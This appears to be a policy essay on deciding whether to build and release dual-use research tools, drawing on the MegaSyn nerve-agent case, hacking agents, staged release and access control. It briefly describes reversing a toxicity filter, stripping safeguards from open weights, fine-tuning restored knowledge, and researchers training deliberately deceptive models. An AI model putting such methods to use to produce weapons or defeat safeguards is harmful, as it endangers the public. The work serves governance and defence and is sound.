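# Deciding whether to build dual-use research tools: preconditions, adversarial baselines and code release

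## What the decision to build involves

Dual-use research tools are programs, models and datasets whose ordinary function can serve both protection and harm. A program that finds software flaws helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to break in, and a model that designs proteins can propose a vaccine component or a toxin. Researchers in AI, computer security and the life sciences make such tools and have long argued about when to publish them. They have paid less attention to whether a team should build a given tool and what it should have ready before it starts. In a drug company's experiment made public in 2022, nobody asked these questions until the work was finished.

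### The 2022 drug-discovery case

The small company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals searches for rare-disease drugs with MegaSyn, a generative model that proposes new molecules. MegaSyn normally rewards predicted activity against a disease target and penalises predicted toxicity. In 2021 the company was due to give a talk at a Swiss government conference on technologies relevant to chemical and biological weapons. Its chief executive, Sean Ekins, was running out of time to prepare the talk and suggested reversing the toxicity filter. "I hadn't given it a lot of thought," he said in Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022). Fabio Urbina, the scientist who looked after the code, made a few copy-and-paste changes, started the program and went home.

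In less than six hours the program produced 40,000 molecules that scored within the team's threshold. They included VX, a nerve agent that kills in doses of a few milligrams, many other known warfare agents, and new molecules predicted to be more toxic than VX. These figures come from a commentary that Urbina, Ekins and two colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Ekins reprints part of the commentary in a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. The program ran on ordinary equipment, an in-house server according to the commentary and a 2015 Mac according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

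Ekins and Urbina's doubts came after they had run the program. Ekins told Radiolab that he could not sleep and kept thinking they should not have done it. According to Scientific American, the two wondered whether merely running the program had crossed an ethical line, and they decided not to narrow down the results or test any of the substances. Urbina encrypted the file and kept it on a computer with no internet connection. The company described the work publicly without the specifics, and Ekins refused when White House officials asked for the list of molecules.

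Researchers still disagree about how dangerous the list was. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told both outlets that a design is a long way from a weapon. Von Csefalvay (2022) objected in *A different shade of grey* that the world already had enough chemical weapons without AI inventing more. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of drug-design methods, probably gives the fairest reading, which is that the case showed how easily someone can redirect such a model, but not that any particular structure is toxic, since nobody made or tested one.

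In later slides, Ekins calls for a benefit-risk assessment before work starts and asks, "Should the work even be done?" The 2022 commentary had blamed a lack of training for the failure to ask this question. Evans (2022), in *When All Research Is Dual Use*, thought this explanation too narrow, because institutional culture, economics and politics also determine which questions researchers ask. The sequence of events supports Evans, since the idea, the code and the run all came within about a day, and the outside reviews that Ekins records took place only once there was a text to review.

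### The kinds of tool

MegaSyn designs small molecules. The tools most similar to it are biological design tools, which *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) describes as systems that learn from biological data and can help design new proteins or other biological agents. These tools can be cheap to train. RoseTTAFold, a popular open-source model that predicts protein structure, would have cost about $10,000 to train at 2023 prices.

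Exploit-finding agents are language models that run in a loop, choosing and carrying out attacks on computer systems. A company can develop one unintentionally. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026), Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview specifically for security work, but claimed that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and then limited public access to it.

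Two further kinds of tool serve mainly to test AI systems. Automated attack generators try large numbers of inputs to find ones that make a model break its rules, which shows developers where its defences fail. Researchers also deliberately train models to misbehave, for instance to deceive or to hide a planted fault, and then check whether their methods can detect this. In a variant called malicious fine-tuning, testers train their own model further to find the most harm anyone could do with it.

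### Four decisions, and what each leaves open

"Building" covers several steps that a team can approve or refuse separately. The drug-discovery case ran through all of them.

| Decision | In the 2022 case | What the team can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the idea | Ekins proposes reversing the filter | Nearly everything; only a few people know the idea |
| Build | Urbina changes the code | The code, by deleting it, but not what he now knows |
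| Run | The program works overnight and leaves a file of molecules | The file, but not the knowledge of how to produce it again |
| Release | A talk and a commentary describe the work; the list stays locked away | Nothing that outsiders have already read or copied |

How much each step matters depends on the tool. A molecule generator does no damage while it runs, because its output is a list. A program that acts on networks can damage systems outside the test, and deleting the program afterwards does not undo that damage. Such work therefore depends on containment, the technical isolation that keeps a tool under test from affecting anything else. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a prototype of a self-spreading program that works out its attacks as it goes. The researchers sought guidance from their university before public release, and those conversations shaped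 their plans for containment and access and their choice of what to publish.

A team can also release a tool in parts. In a staged release, it publishes the tool in steps and watches for misuse between them. With tiered access, it checks who users are and gives different users different parts of the tool. Neither option remains after open publication. Anyone who has a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can remove its safeguards. Moulange and colleagues cite an image generator whose safety filter a user could disable by deleting one line of code.

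A released tool may also become more capable without further work by its makers. Many hacking agents are thin programs around someone else's language model, and users can swap in a better one. Happe and colleagues report that success rates for one existing agent, cochise, rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models released around the end of 2025. If a team judged such a tool too weak to worry about in 2024, that judgment was based on weaker models and may no longer hold.

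### Why a release gate cannot do all the work

A release gate is a rule that a team does not share finished code, data or weights until stated conditions hold. A build gate applies earlier, barring the team from implementing the capability until the conditions hold. Each condition, called a precondition, should be something a person can check, such as a tested sandbox or money set aside for a proper comparison. An if-then commitment ties a gate to a future event: if a given capability appears, named safeguards must be in place before work continues.

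Debate in computer security has traditionally been mostly about release. Happe and colleagues describe the debates that shaped penetration testing, the practice of breaking into systems to find their weaknesses. Those debates were about how to disclose vulnerabilities, release tools and teach people to use them. Happe and colleagues propose withholding a tool that helps attackers much more than defenders, but by then the tool has already been built.

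Once built, a tool can leak. BABL AI's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* notes that the US standards agency NIST treats theft separately from deployment in its draft guidance on misuse. This makes sense because a tool can be stolen before anyone decides whether to release it. The people who build a tool also remember how they did it. Urbina's change to MegaSyn was so small that describing it gave away most of the method, and Ekins conceded to Radiolab that the article told people how to do it even though he withheld the list. Release procedures do not always work as planned, either. The journal's editor and reviewers cut details that the team had left in, but then, according to Ekins, the journal accidentally published the paper before telling the team.

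Once a team has a result, it is also tempted to publish, since publication brings money and prestige, as *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* points out. That essay on AI safety strategy mostly advises against doing research whose findings would be harmful in other hands. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, since revised to cover work up to 2026) audited 54 papers that each presented an autonomous hacking agent. Of the 31 that indicated what happened to the prototype, 21 had released the code, 6 had printed the offensive prompts without the full code, and 4 had withheld the code or restricted access for security reasons. Many researchers publish code on principle, so the count doesn't show how many releases were due to pressure. It does suggest that a team that builds such an agent and plans to decide about release later will probably release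 it.

Moulange and colleagues argue that regulators should mostly target stages of a biological tool's life other than development, because harmful and permissible tools are hard to tell apart at that stage. This is a strong objection to a general rule about what may be built, but a weaker one to a rule that a team sets for itself, since the team knows what it is trying to make.

### Two meanings of "baseline"

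Arguments about building keep appealing to a baseline, and the word has two senses that answer different questions.

An adversarial baseline is the strongest available attack, properly tuned, against which researchers measure a defence or a new attack. It helps them judge what they would learn from a project. Researchers learn very little from a new attack generator that beats only weak, outdated attacks, and a defence that withstands those attacks may still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence.

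The question of harm involves a counterfactual baseline, which is what a person could already do without the new tool. The ability the tool adds beyond that baseline is the marginal uplift. Von Csefalvay used this baseline to criticize the nerve-agent paper, arguing that attackers already have VX.

A team can err in favor of building on both baselines, by setting the adversarial baseline so low that the project looks more instructive than it is and the counterfactual baseline so high that the tool looks harmless.

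The second error is easy to make because the counterfactual baseline is not fixed. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several baselines in use or proposed, including human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, and a company's own previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts them into baselines without modern AI and baselines that include the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers do not consistently say which they mean. The choice can determine the result. Suppose that five tools in a row each add one percentage point to the chance of some attack. Each looks minor compared with the tool before it, but the fifth brings the total increase to five points over the world before any of them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this "boiling frog" pattern, in which total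 risk climbs without any single assessment registering it. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

### The decision as a comparison

With these terms the decision takes a simple form. Let V be the expected value of what the team would learn, H the harm of a serious misuse or accident, p₁ the probability of that harm if the team builds, and p₀ the probability if it does not. Building is worthwhile when

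V > (p₁ − p₀) × H

The right-hand side is expected harm minus the harm that would have happened anyway. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, defines risk as expected harm. The difference has to be absolute rather than relative. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains why by pointing out that heart attacks kill far more people than sharks do, so a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is much worse than a 5% rise in shark deaths.

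Subtracting p₀ removes only harm that would occur regardless, for example because attackers already hold an equivalent tool. The essay *marginal risk is bs* rejects the subtraction altogether as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems, and compares building them to running a biology laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Done properly, the subtraction does not excuse that laboratory. If another laboratory already carries an independent 1% risk, the second raises the monthly chance from 1% to just under 2%, so nearly all of its own risk still counts. The essay's complaint is sound against people who treat a rival's recklessness as permission, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how that attitude could spread, with each company behaving recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

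The same subtraction applies to V, where it is easier to forget. If another group would publish the finding next month, the harm and benefit of building are both smaller.

The limits of a release gate also show up in the arithmetic. For small probabilities,

p₁ − p₀ ≈ a + [r + (1 − r) × l] × m

where a is the chance of a serious accident during the work, r the chance that the team releases the tool, l the chance that the tool or its method gets out if the team does not, and m the added chance of serious misuse once outsiders have it. A release gate acts on r alone. With an invented l of 20%, a team certain never to release still carries a fifth of the misuse risk of open publication, and all of the accident risk. A team that declines to build removes every term, including V. Preconditions such as tested containment and good security lower a and l before there is anything to lose.

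A team can estimate some of these quantities much better than others. The accident term is the easiest to estimate, because engineers can test containment with harmless programs before the dangerous one exists. A team can also partly investigate V in advance. BlueDot's *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity*, a guide for course participants, recommends testing whether a tool would be useful to defenders before starting on it. For familiar crimes, a team can estimate p₀ from past records. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) bases its estimates on past frequencies, case histories and incident reports, and has a domain expert review each scenario in full. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to scenarios such as ransomware against small firms, first without AI and then with all the attackers making full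 use of it.

The misuse term m is the weakest estimate, especially for autonomous agents. Happe and colleagues argue that older security tools had a countable set of actions, limited impact and a user population restricted by skill, and that agents loosen all three limits. A team that doesn't know who will use a tool or what it will do can give little more than a range for m. H is no easier to estimate when the harm has no precedent. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* questions whether a safety researcher's contribution is negligible given what other researchers would do anyway. Hundreds of thousands of people work in AI, but the essay's rough guess is that only about ten would be doing work similar enough to count.

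Few teams write down any such comparison. Of the 54 papers in Happe and Cito's audit, 57% acknowledged dual use, 15% reported a concrete measure against it, and only 4 explicitly weighed harms against benefits and stated a decision. Some of the other teams may have weighed them without reporting it. Authors have a growing incentive to report. For 2026, the USENIX Security conference expects them to weigh harms and state their decision to proceed, and all six security conferences in the audit reserve the right to reject papers over ethics. But these rules apply when authors submit a paper, usually after they have run the agent.

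Because the numbers are so imprecise, people who accept the same comparison still support different policies. Some think teams should build a tool first and decide on release afterwards, because only a working tool shows how large the danger is. Others think teams should not build until stated preconditions hold, because accidents and leaks can happen before any decision about release. A third group thinks some tools should never be built, because no precondition would reduce the possible harm enough.

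## The view that teams should build first and settle release afterwards

Supporters of building first argue that a team knows little about a tool until it has a working version. Designers of a flaw-finding program cannot tell from a plan which flaws it will find, how reliably it will work or whether it will be of much use to defenders. Once the program runs, they can test all of this and still choose whom to share it with. Some dangerous abilities are also unplanned, as those of Claude Mythos Preview were, and a rule against building hacking tools would probably not have applied to that model.

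In the open form of this view, the team publishes the finished tool. In the restricted form, the team studies the tool first, then shares only the safer parts or gives the whole tool only to selected people.

An example with invented numbers shows why the restricted form is attractive and what it depends on. Suppose a tool is equally likely to turn out mostly defensive, in which case releasing it does 10 units of good, or mostly harmful, in which case releasing it does 30 units of damage. A team that always releases loses 10 units on average, and a team that never builds gains nothing. A team that builds the tool, tests it and releases it only if it proves defensive gains 5 on average. That gain falls to 2 if a withheld harmful tool leaks a fifth of the time, and to zero if it leaks a third of the time. If leaks happen a fifth of the time and tests also mistake a harmful tool for a defensive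 one a fifth of the time, the team does slightly worse than by not building. Accidents during the work would lower the figures further.

### The case for open release

The argument for openness comes largely from computer security. Full disclosure means publishing everything known about a software flaw, often with code that demonstrates it. Supporters argue that attackers may already know about the flaw, that users who hear about it can protect themselves before a fix exists, and that companies fix flaws sooner once they are public. Many researchers prefer coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes after an agreed delay, so the details normally become public under either practice.

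Demonstration code matters because many reports of flaws are wrong. Programs that inspect software without running it raise false alarms, and attackers cannot exploit some real flaws in the setting where they occur. *Automated Exploit and Security Test Generation* (Bui, Iannone and colleagues, 2026) reviews 67 studies of tools that write exploits or security tests automatically. Defenders use the output to show that a flaw is exploitable, judge how serious it is and check that a repair works. The code need not be destructive, because a proof of concept carries a harmless payload and only shows that the flaw is real. An exploit becomes a weapon when its payload is harmful. A large bank can employ people to write demonstration code, but a hospital or a volunteer software project usually cannot and depends on what others publish.

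Openness also lets other researchers check results. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a white paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), describes the dispute that followed when *Nature* published AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, without its code. A group of researchers complained in an open letter that the peer reviewers had not received the code either. The public version accepted only ten submissions a day and certain small molecules, so outsiders could not test the claims properly. The letter's signatories also expected other laboratories to waste time and money rebuilding the model. Researchers had already recreated AlphaFold2 as the open-source OpenFold. If a rival group will rebuild a withheld tool anyway, withholding it delays access and leads to duplicated work.

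Publication does not guarantee that anyone can repeat the work, though. Of the 67 studies that Bui and colleagues reviewed, 31 had a tool that the reviewers could still reach. Another 6 had dead links, 3 offered the tool on request and 27 did not mention availability. Only 6 of the 31 reachable tools came with a ready-made software environment, and several needed expert interpretation or elaborate setup. The reproducibility argument is sound, but it supports publishing maintained, documented code more than a one-time upload.

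The complaint that secrecy favours large laboratories has become more pressing as companies restrict more of their models. *TIME* described this trend in April 2026, according to *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026), a notice from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven partner organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. It also reports that Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Smaller projects did get help, but Anthropic decided which ones, and defenders outside its list could not run the model.

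Supporters of open code can also point to a legal fight over encryption. The US government had classed cryptography as a munition since 1954, and exporting it without approval was a crime. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper on Snuffle, an encryption algorithm he had written, along with its source code. The State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get an export licence. He sued with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and in 1996 a federal district court in California held that source code is speech under the First Amendment. In 2000 a federal appeals court also ruled for Peter Junger, a law professor who could not discuss encryption software in a class with foreign students. By then the government had dropped most limits on exporting retail and open-source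 encryption. The old rules had made American companies sell weaker encryption abroad just when online commerce needed strong encryption.

These rulings limit what the US government can forbid, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on the point. A research team with a legal right to publish still has to decide whether it should. The rulings can even support caution before building, because if officials cannot easily stop anyone from publishing finished code, preventing a harmful release depends mostly on the builders' own restraint.

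Neither precedent fits every dual-use tool. The published details of a single flaw lose most of their value to attackers once users install a patch, but a program that finds flaws keeps finding new ones, including in software that nobody maintains. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, and officials feared losing the ability to read other people's messages, whereas an autonomous attack program acts on other people's systems. The case for openness is therefore strongest for tools that demonstrate known flaws with harmless payloads and weakest for tools that find and exploit unknown flaws on their own.

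### Staged release since GPT-2

Staged release became famous with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it feared misuse such as convincing fake news. In May it began publishing successively larger versions. In June Jack Clark, then its policy director, told the US Congress that the approach was a prototype for responsible norms. OpenAI's policy team reported on the effects of the decision about six months after the announcement, and the company released the full model in November.

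The harms feared from GPT-2 did not appear, but their absence is weak evidence about whether its staged release worked. According to The Decoder, one likely reason was that people already had alternatives. Withholding a model delays access only until others catch up, and Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said in 2019 that staging had not been particularly useful for GPT-2 because others could easily replicate the work. She thought it might still set a useful precedent.

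Few companies copied the approach. Most settled on testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through its own servers, and Meta released its LLaMA models openly. Anthropic went back to withholding with Mythos Preview. It planned to develop new safeguards on a less dangerous model in its Opus series before making models as capable as Mythos broadly available. Security professionals would be able to apply for verification if the safeguards obstructed their work.

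Staged release depends on an early version giving some warning of what a later one can do. Anthropic's own figures suggest that this can fail. On a test built from flaws in the Firefox browser, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Watching how people misused Opus 4.6 would have taught a developer little about a model that much better at writing exploits.

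### Publishing some parts and withholding others

A team can also divide a tool by part, publishing what helps others check the work and withholding what would help them misuse it. Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) explicitly adopted this approach, called asymmetric release, in *Willing but Unable*, a study of language models that write code. They published aggregate results and their evaluation harness, which consists of the programs that classify, validate and score the models' answers. They withheld the altered models, the scripts for altering those particular models, and the flawed code the models had written. Once a venue accepts the paper, researchers who have an institutional affiliation and state a research purpose will be able to get the altered models on request.

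Under this arrangement, an outsider can inspect how the team scored its results and apply the same scoring to other models. Repeating the original experiment requires access to the withheld models or the skill to recreate them. The policy costs little, which makes it practical for a university group. However, the affiliation rule shuts out independent security researchers, who are among the defenders that supporters of openness speak for. The published part may also carry some risk, since anyone trying to rebuild a withheld component can use a scoring program to measure progress.

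Biosecurity researchers have made a similar division between what to publish and what to withhold, with far less material. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of tests that measure whether AI agents can carry out practical molecular biology tasks. The team published the test design and results but left out the wording of the most sensitive task.

### Tiered access for biology and computer security

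Tiered access requires developers to decide which abilities belong in which tier, and Liu and colleagues made a proposal based on measurements. They tested eight models on tasks scored from 0 to 1 and paid biologists with programming experience to attempt the same tasks, for a total of 175 hours.

| Task | Mean human score | Scores of models that answered | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 | Tiered |
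| Programming a laboratory robot to assemble DNA | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 | Tiered |
| Getting a sequence past the screening that DNA suppliers use | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 | Safeguards for all users |

The proposal separates abilities with many ordinary uses from one that mainly defeats a safety measure. Accredited researchers would get access to the tiered abilities through know-your-customer checks, in which a provider verifies its users' identities. The human scores probably understate what experts can do, because the tests made them write programs for jobs they normally do with dedicated design software. But the ranking of tasks by sensitivity does not depend on those scores.

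An access tier works only if other suppliers of the same ability have one too. Three of the eight models refused every attempt at the screening task, and a fourth refused more than 90% of them. The two open-weight models generally complied, and scored 0.57 and 0.44. Someone denied access by one company could therefore use one of those models instead, although with less success than the best model had.

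In computer security the same idea is called differential access, and it aims to give defenders a head start as well as to keep attackers out. A developer first assesses what a model could do for each side. It then sets a concrete goal, such as repairing flaws in widely used free software, and selects defenders who can handle the model securely and whose work protects many others. The developer offers modest abilities to everyone and actively promotes them, gives riskier ones to vetted users whom it monitors, and limits the most dangerous to a handful of people. Withholding too much is also dangerous, since attackers may steal or develop a similar model while defenders go without.

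A small business or a school would rarely qualify for the upper tiers. The developer can still help it indirectly, by giving access to the firms that supply its software or by having a trusted operator keep the tool and run simulated attacks on its behalf. This answers much of the case for open release, because defenders without attack teams need to know where they are weak, and someone else can find that out for them. However, they lose the freedom to run a test whenever they like without asking permission.

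### GRAM, a model with removable parts

Tiering access to a single AI model is technically awkward. Filters and trained refusals leave the dangerous knowledge inside the model, where a determined user may reach it. A developer could instead train a separate model for each tier, leaving the relevant material out of its training data, but each tier then adds the cost of training another model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which the research company AE Studio developed in collaboration with Anthropic.

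A language model processes text in layers, each containing a large block of artificial neurons. GRAM adds a small block to every layer for each restricted subject. The main experiment restricted virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. When the model trains on ordinary text, its general parts learn as usual. When it trains on virology text, the general parts and the virology block predict the next word together. The virology block always learns from the errors, but the general parts learn from them only some of the time, with a probability of one half in this experiment. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies this by describing the general parts as frozen during such text. Over time, most of the specialised knowledge collects in the small block.

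After training, an operator can switch each block on or off. If x is what enters a layer, then

output = C(x) + m₁A₁(x) + m₂A₂(x) + m₃A₃(x) + m₄A₄(x)

where C is the general block, each A is the block for one subject, and each m is 1 if the operator leaves that block in and 0 if not. Four switches give 2⁴, or 16, versions of the model from one training run.

Roland and colleagues compared each version with an ordinary model trained on everything. A version's score was the fraction of training the ordinary model had completed when it reached the same accuracy. In a trial on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it kept, and separately trained, filtered models scored 0.96. On one removed topic, GRAM fell to 0.61 and the filtered model to 0.65. Neither score is near zero, presumably because general skill with language helps a model considerably on any topic. In the experiment with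 the dual-use subjects, GRAM again removed knowledge about as well as filtering did. In further trials with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removal was more effective in larger models.

The team also tried to restore the removed knowledge by further training. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering and much better than unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. But the simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens (words or pieces of words) per subject, while the training data had roughly 40 million. Roland and colleagues call this a limited adversary and expect an attacker with much more data to recover part of the knowledge, even from filtered models. Their scores also measure how well a model predicts text rather than how well it performs a task. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary, has not used GRAM in any production Claude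 model and is unsure whether it ever will. It also says some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

GRAM suits the restricted form of build-first unusually well, because a company can train the whole model and decide afterwards who gets access to which subject. But the company still holds a version with every block in place, and anyone who stole a copy would get access to every subject.

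### Repairing the defence before publication

The best example of building first and releasing with restrictions comes from biology. Companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests for dangerous sequences. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a 2024 preprint, calls DNA synthesis a key choke point because it is the step where a protein designed on a computer starts to become a physical substance. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* traces the research to Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, who wondered what AI tools that can design new proteins would mean for known toxins.

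*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether screening software still recognised dangerous proteins after AI tools had redesigned them. Thousands of the redesigned versions passed undetected. The team worked with four commercial DNA companies to test their screening methods and develop patches, according to Horvitz's page on *The Paraphrase Project*. Defenders had the fix before the paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, and the team placed sensitive material under managed access instead of printing it. Microsoft likens the discovery to a "zero day", a software flaw unknown to its makers, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect because the team was looking for weaknesses in advance, not repairing an active breach.

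This is strong evidence that building can serve defence, since the companies could hardly have patched a weakness that nobody had measured. But the circumstances were favourable, because a few suppliers could test and update their software, and they took part in the work. A team with a new flaw-finding program may face millions of users who each have to install a repair. The patch also did not settle the matter, and in July 2026 the same group published a further paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026).

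Restriction is much harder to arrange after the results are known. A US advisory board at first recommended that journals delete key methods from two bird flu studies and share the details only with scientists it considered responsible. This proved impossible in practice and in law. A divided board then supported full publication, and both papers came out in 2012.

### Removable safeguards and the cost of access

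Critics of the restricted form object that safeguards do not last once outsiders can edit the source code or retrain the model, as with the image generator and its one-line safety filter. Leaving dangerous data out of training offers only limited protection. Rivera gives the example of Evo, a model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, and the model performed poorly on those viruses. Shortly after the release, someone fine-tuned it on the missing genomes. GRAM is designed to match the effect of filtering, so a GRAM model released with open weights and its virology block deleted would probably be vulnerable to the same kind of fine-tuning.

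The usual reply is that the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model remotely. The developer can then monitor requests, limit use and prevent further training. But legitimate researchers then cannot adapt the model to their own data or build it into other tools. Rivera notes that limits on a technology's hazardous uses often damage its harmless ones too.

Remote access also costs money, and many makers of biological design tools work at universities. A university group would need servers that can handle all its users, and it would have to build and maintain the access system, probably without extra money or staff. It would also have to judge which applicants to trust, which few biologists are trained to do. Rivera concludes that the servers alone would cost too much for most academic groups. He also thinks managed access is the wrong measure for current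 biological design tools, because security experts have not yet defined which of the tools' abilities are dangerous. The tests in *ABC-Bench* have since helped define dangerous abilities for general-purpose AI agents, but they do not measure specialised design models.

The objection applies more to hosted models than to restriction in general. Withholding a few files, as Carleo and colleagues did, requires no servers, although somebody still has to read the requests for them. For models that need hosting, Rivera proposes using the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, which already own large computers and know how to protect classified research. He also points to All of Us, a US health research programme that controls access to genetic and medical data. Under its system, an institution takes responsibility for its researchers, who complete training and pass an examination once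 and need not apply again for each project. A shared host could use the same system, so that individual laboratories would not have to do the vetting themselves.

A hosting service like this has to be running before a laboratory finishes its tool. Otherwise, a group that completes a risky model and then finds it cannot afford a host must either publish the model openly or withhold it, and academic careers encourage publishing.

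## The view that preconditions should be met before building

One possible precondition is that a hosting service be ready before a laboratory finishes its tool. Supporters of build gates think a team needs to meet several others before it starts building. Otherwise, they argue, the team takes on all the risk of a dangerous tool and may never gain the knowledge that would justify that risk.

Proponents of this view accept that a team can learn things from a working tool that it can't learn from any plan. But they argue that the team needs a strong adversarial baseline to interpret what the tool does, and that somebody has to be able to use the result. If the team finds a real weakness but has no contact with the people who could repair it, the finding may help attackers more than defenders.

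A rough formula shows how these conditions interact. Suppose the value of a project, V, is

V ≈ q × d × B

where q is the chance that the team can tell what its result means, d the chance that a defender acts on it, and B the benefit if both happen. Take invented numbers, with B at 20 units and the added expected harm at 4. A team with a good baseline (q = 0.9) and a willing defender (d = 0.8) can expect 14.4 units of value. Without the baseline, q might fall to 0.3 and the value to 4.8, barely more than the harm. With the baseline but no willing defender, d might be 0.2 and the value 3.6, so the project is no longer worthwhile. Containment affects the harm instead. If poor containment raised the expected harm to 10, only the team with both a baseline and a defender would still have a reason to build.

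The order of work also matters. A team that leaves the baseline until last will probably have little money left for it and be reluctant to accept that the finished tool is no better than an old one. Starting with the baseline can also make the tool unnecessary. If a properly tuned existing attack defeats the defence under study, the team has its finding without creating a new capability.

People who favour building first reply that nobody can write sensible conditions for a tool that does not exist yet. A build gate can partly address this by letting a team make a harmless prototype, such as a flaw finder that works only on practice software with planted flaws. A prototype does not help with abilities nobody planned, as with Claude Mythos Preview, so for those the gate has to depend on what the system turns out to be able to do.

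### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky described preconditions of this kind, called if-then commitments, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He had helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea the year before. A complete if-then commitment has a trigger, a safeguard, a test and a consequence if the test fails, such as delaying deployment or development.

In Karnofsky's main example, the trigger is a model that could guide a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. He adds in his notes that this person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months but no relevant expertise, and that a chance of success above 10% could count as substantial. The example's two safeguards allow the developer to offer such a model only if determined users reliably fail to get this advice from it, and to store it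 only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights.

Testing for the trigger is difficult because the ideal experiment would have volunteers make and release a weapon. Developers mostly give the model easier tasks, such as questions about biology. If it does badly on those, it would probably also fail at the real task, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it would succeed. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, making the safeguards compulsory once tests show the ability is near. The safeguards also need to be tested by a separate team, which tries to get dangerous help from the model and approves them only if the attempt fails.

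A developer that cannot provide the safeguards should neither deploy nor even store such a model. Karnofsky says this probably means pausing development when warning signs appear. The rule has a political advantage because people who disagree about the danger can all accept it. People who think the ability will appear soon get safeguards soon, and people who doubt it will ever appear can agree because they expect the rule to require little beyond testing.

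Large companies have written rules of this kind that apply before release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before a model with "High" capability is deployed. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the company policies it compares include conditions for halting development. These rules start at a very high level of danger, so they would not cover most tools that a university group might build.

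The US National Academies have recommended a milder version of this approach for biology, which calls for monitoring and assessment but doesn't require anyone to stop work. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) quotes their advice that the government should watch for new datasets as well as new models. For example, if data linking viral sequences to disease severity become available, officials should evaluate whether AI models can predict or design dangerous traits. Good data are needed to train such a model, so watching for them gives earlier warning than testing the finished model.

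A research team can use the same form. If it plans to build a dangerous ability, the plan itself is the trigger, and the safeguards apply from the first day. For abilities it didn't plan for, the team can promise to stop work if a prototype starts finding exploitable flaws outside its practice software, and to resume only when containment passes a new test. Karnofsky concedes that the form suits large, distinct catastrophes better than harm that builds up through many small incidents. This limitation matters for hacking tools, because their misuse may consist of thousands of minor thefts with no obvious point at which to set a trigger.

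### The preconditions and the evidence for them

*A written threat model* describes who might misuse the tool, what they could do with it and how the work itself could cause an accident. A team should write and date it before starting to code, and make it specific enough to rule something out. A document that would fit any project in the field is poor evidence that this precondition has been met. Long (2026) writes in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for. They overlook risks of their own making if the boundary is too tight, and have to answer for things they cannot control if it is too wide. He also notes that they usually consider harm from intended use and leave out deliberate misuse. A team that copies an engineering template unchanged would therefore miss the main danger of a dual-use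 tool. BlueDot suggests asking who would benefit if the finished tool became public, and reconsidering the project if the answer includes bad actors and the team has no plan for controlled access.

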